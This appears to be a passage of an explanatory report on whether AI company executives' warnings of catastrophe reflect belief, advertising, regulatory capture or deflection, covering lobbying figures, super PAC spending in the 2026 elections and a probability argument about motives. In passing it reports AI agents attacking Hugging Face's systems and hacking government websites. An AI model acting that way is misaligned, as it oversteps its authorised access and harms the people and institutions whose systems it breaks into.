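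Agreements like this can break down when circumstances change. Suppose both sides support an audit agency because one wants tests for bias and the other wants tests for loss of control. If Congress then halves the agency's budget, they have no shared basis for deciding which tests to drop. Stix and Maas also warn that a quick agreement can end a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy.

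Their last warning is about agreements too vague to require anything. Few would object to the statement "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", but it doesn't commit anyone to specific action, as a certificate requiring particular safety tests would. The 2026 promises to embed evaluators in AI companies are somewhere in between. Stosz, whose organisation tests models for several of those companies, told the Associated Press that it was still "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means".

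## Whether the warnings serve the companies that make them

In September 2026, when Amodei and Altman asked the industry to slow down, investors expected both of their companies to go public. Critics have long suspected that executives gain something by warning people about their own products, though the simplest explanation is that the executives believe their warnings. The warnings might advertise how powerful the products are, lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or draw attention away from rules on present harms that would cost the companies more.

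An executive can have several of these motives at once, but each explanation leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Warnings that began before there was money in them, and support for rules that cost the company something | Warnings that stop when they become inconvenient, or opposition to most binding rules |
| Advertising | Warnings that stress the power of the company's own models, timed for launches and fundraising | Warnings that lose the company sales or expose its failures |
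| Burdening smaller rivals | Support for costly rules with no exemption for small firms, from large companies in general | Requests to exempt small firms, or silence from other large companies |
| Deflection | Talk of extinction when rules on present harms are close | Opposition to rules on catastrophe too, or open discussion of discrimination |

### Warnings that came before the revenue

Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Musk was already warning about AI in 2014. They had no chatbot to advertise then, and hardly any legislators were writing AI rules that the warnings could distract them from. But fear of AI was useful to Altman well before OpenAI had customers, because the new laboratory attracted donors and researchers by promising to develop AI safely.

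If Altman mainly wanted to advertise, he should have warned more as OpenAI grew, but for a while he warned less. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. This counts against the advertising explanation, but it doesn't fit a steady belief in the risk very well either. His warnings faded around the time OpenAI was opposing California's SB 1047, and they returned after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He may have changed his mind both times.

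Larger companies would gain from many of the same effects. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, so both would profit from hype, and both could easily afford to comply with strict rules. Yet Nadella and Bezos played down the danger, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. The silence of Meta and Nvidia is weaker evidence against a self-interested motive for the warnings, because rules that kept out small developers could hurt Meta's open models and lose Nvidia customers.

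For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, or AI with unintended goals. There can't be many such developers in the sample, and it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they weren't listed. It is also easy for a company to include a sentence about bias in an annual report. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole uses fear of runaway AI to avoid talking about discrimination.

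### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to regulatory capture, because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for advice, and those experts often work for the companies.

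Altman's 2023 proposal for licences fits this explanation best, but most of what the companies did later does not fit it. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Anthropic's framework would exempt companies below its financial thresholds, which a company trying to keep out start-ups would be unlikely to propose.

But the exemptions don't help a rival that has just outgrown them. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. The largest companies could therefore gain an advantage over medium-sized ones even if every start-up were exempt.

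*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but concedes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats", meaning regulations that protect them from competition. It adds that large technology firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage instead.

A company can also gain protection from competitors without any new law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the biggest AI companies were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and large technology firms. If those backers agreed, smaller labs would struggle to get money and computing power. The companies' record on legislation can't disprove this theory, because the theory doesn't depend on new laws.

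Competition law raises a related problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI lobbied that summer for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Sharing warnings about dangerous faults may prevent accidents. But the slowdown Amodei wants would require rivals to agree on limits to progress, which is close to agreeing on release dates, and customers could end up paying more for older models.

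People who accuse others of seeking regulatory capture can have their own interests, as LeCun did when he accused Hassabis while working for Meta. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that term for the tactic, in which an industry tries to avoid regulation by complaining of capture.

### Whether the warnings are a diversion

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives have improved on the tobacco industry's methods. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to keep asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril says AI executives instead direct attention to threats that don't exist yet, which makes current harms seem small and suggests that only the companies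 can control what they have made.

He points out that the pause letter appeared while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. He also writes that earlier documents on AI's risks, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

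This is good evidence that the warnings changed how officials talked, but weaker evidence of a plan by the companies to escape regulation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign the pause letter. The final AI Act kept its rules on hiring and credit and gave developers of the most capable models new duties, so the companies ended up with more regulation. OpenAI had also lobbied more directly against the high-risk rules in its 2022 paper on GPT-3.

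Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco executives played down risks, and they think deliberately frightening people would be risky for an AI company because it would probably lead to stricter rules now. Something like this happened to Anthropic in 2026. It had publicised its models' ability to attack computer systems, and in June the US government used export controls to stop the spread of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. Anthropic may still have intended the publicity as advertising, but advertising that gets a product suspended serves the company poorly.

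Deflection also doesn't explain much of what happened in Colorado, where trade groups and other businesses that had never warned of extinction did most of the lobbying.

### A study of regulatory capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and the researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

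Under Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture, a company that gets the law it wanted hasn't necessarily captured anyone, because the law may be a good one. The researchers asked the experts how the industry was trying to influence policy, and these channels came up most often:

- setting the agenda, by steering officials towards particular problems and solutions (15 interviews)
- direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13)
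- influence on academic research, mainly through funding and access to computing power (10)
- withholding information about models or releasing it selectively (9)
- status, when officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige (7)
- influence on the media (7)

Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought AI developers had no reason to want barriers yet because they hadn't made a business out of their models. That reason is outdated now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares. The other said legal barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars, which still makes sense for companies that build the most advanced models but not for small companies that adapt open ones.

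The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety. Another, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that competitors had to do it too. California's SB 53, which mostly wrote the leading labs' existing practice into law, fits the second account well, but it also fits the first, since a company worried about safety would want its rivals to take the same precautions.

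One AI ethics researcher gave an example of deflection unrelated to extinction. The researcher thought that too much attention to AI-generated text and images let police and military use of AI go unnoticed.

Most of the experts didn't think that the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about its influence. The study is small, and the figures count how often a channel came up, not how well it worked. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they see AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

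### The share offerings

Rolfes also told the Associated Press that the September 2026 calls for caution seemed designed to win over investors before the share offerings and to prepare for the midterm elections, after which the political climate might become less favorable to the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

The reply is accurate, but Amodei's request for a slowdown was new. It came before an expected share offering and two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing fits both explanations. A better test will be whether Anthropic and OpenAI still want binding rules after they have sold their shares.

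The warnings might not raise the price of those shares. Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" gives investors reason to buy as well as to worry, and those who fear a disaster or a ban may prefer a company that looks careful. But investors also pay for growth, and Nvidia's shares fell two days after his essay because of fears about a slowdown. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed out that the company had paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than a speech that a company believes its warnings, because it delays products. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause, since another attack by its agents could have led to lawsuits.

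Amodei's essay also resembles a good advertisement in that its main example was a competitor's failure. Anthropic didn't publicly disclose its own models' incidents involving government websites until about four weeks later.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic registered to lobby the federal government for the first time in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Meta spent $5.1 million in the same three months, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

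The AI companies' lobbying spending has since caught up with that of some older companies. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cited Financial Times figures showing that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. Fakti reported that Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled in a year and OpenAI's had almost doubled, so each must have spent roughly $1.2 million in the first half of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, bringing their totals for the first nine months to $5.64 million and $3.75 million.

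Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae puts its total at $640,000 for 2024, $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. The last figure looks too high. Infobae also reports that Nvidia's spending rose 53.5% between the second and third quarters, so the total would mean it spent about $2.5 million in the first quarter. But UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* describes the third quarter as the first in which Nvidia spent more than $2 million. Companies can also choose between two accounting methods, which makes their figures harder to compare.

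These sums are small next to the companies' other costs, and they don't show which side a company took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point and adds that spending isn't evidence of success. Anthropic, for example, reported lobbying on a bill that would make data centres pay more of their own electricity costs, but the entry alone doesn't show whether the company wanted the bill to pass. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the industry was trying both to deter regulation and to get government support.

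### The super PACs

AI companies and their founders spent far more on elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that it had raised over $100 million by that November and that its donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta launched two super PACs, one of which promised tens of millions of dollars for state candidates friendly to AI.

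Public First, the network that includes Public First Action, wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The table shows the two networks' results in the November 2026 elections, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
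| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but it mostly backed them in seats they were expected to win. Its riskier choices did badly. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a state that usually votes heavily Republican. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. She combined the two industries, so her figure doesn't show how candidates backed by AI groups did.

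The most expensive fight between the two networks was in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a law the group disliked. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The network may have wanted to warn other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said it was trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If she is right, election results understate the network's influence, because nobody can count the bills that frightened legislators decided not to introduce.

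The contest is awkward for OpenAI because Brockman, its president, was financing a campaign against a legislator for writing a law on catastrophic risk while the company was moving towards support for such laws. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reported that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. The money was their own, and Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network in September. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which is a criticism of the results more than of the aim.

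Public First's record is better evidence that Anthropic means what it says, because the network helped elect people who want to regulate Anthropic. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. A company trying to divert attention from present harms would have little reason to help Rutinel get into Congress. But Anthropic could also gain from having allies in a Democratic Congress, and Public First may have picked Rutinel mainly because he could win.

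Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, but Public First apparently outspent Leading the Future in these elections.

### Whether company warnings replace laws

Kokotajlo objects that the companies' talk uses up the public's willingness to act without producing anything useful. He had advised Coxon, the Anthropic researcher, before Coxon resigned and called for a pause. Within weeks, executives were discussing evaluators of their own choosing and signing a voluntary accord.

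The companies only partly answered this in their replies to the Associated Press. Anthropic's long record of asking for regulation shows that it wants some kind of law, though its draft AEGIS Act would have made it hard for officials to stop a model. Bourgeois said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Kokotajlo is concerned that it will depend only on what the companies do themselves.

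Public concern hadn't faded by November. NDTV Profit cited an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Trump had also rejected binding rules on the companies before they signed the accord, so their warnings probably didn't prevent a law from passing that autumn. Kokotajlo could still be right about 2027 if the new Congress accepts embedded evaluators and audits instead of a power to stop dangerous models.

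### Why a motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true

Cigarette companies had an obvious motive to deny that smoking caused cancer, and people were right to distrust them. But researchers proved them wrong by comparing smokers with non-smokers, not by pointing to the motive. Similarly, Amodei could profit from frightening people and still be right about the danger, or he could be sincere and wrong.

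A motive affects how much anyone should learn from a warning. Suppose someone, judging only by incidents and research, thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that an executive knows whether it does, and would warn the public 90% of the time if the risk were serious and 30% of the time if it weren't. In 100 such cases, the executive would give 18 true warnings and 24 false ones. Hearing a warning should therefore raise the person's estimate from 20% to 18 out of 42, or about 43%.

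If warnings were so profitable that the executive would give one 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, there would be 18 true warnings and 72 false ones, and the chance would stay at 20%. The warning would then be worthless as evidence, but the estimate wouldn't fall below 20%, because the incidents and research would still be there. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because Altman has shares to sell.

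Huang sells chips and Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so their reassurances also deserve some skepticism. People with less to gain also disagree. Bengio and Hinton fear extinction, while Melanie Mitchell considers that risk speculative. Some evidence doesn't depend on a developer's word, such as Hugging Face's account of the attack on its systems and Transluce's discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites.

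A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. If a company reports that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, or that its latest safeguards work, the public has to trust the company unless an independent evaluator can examine the model.

A company's self-interest also matters when it proposes a remedy, because a true warning can come with a law written to suit whoever gives the warning. A legislator could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still write a stricter bill than the one his company was showing to Congress in October.
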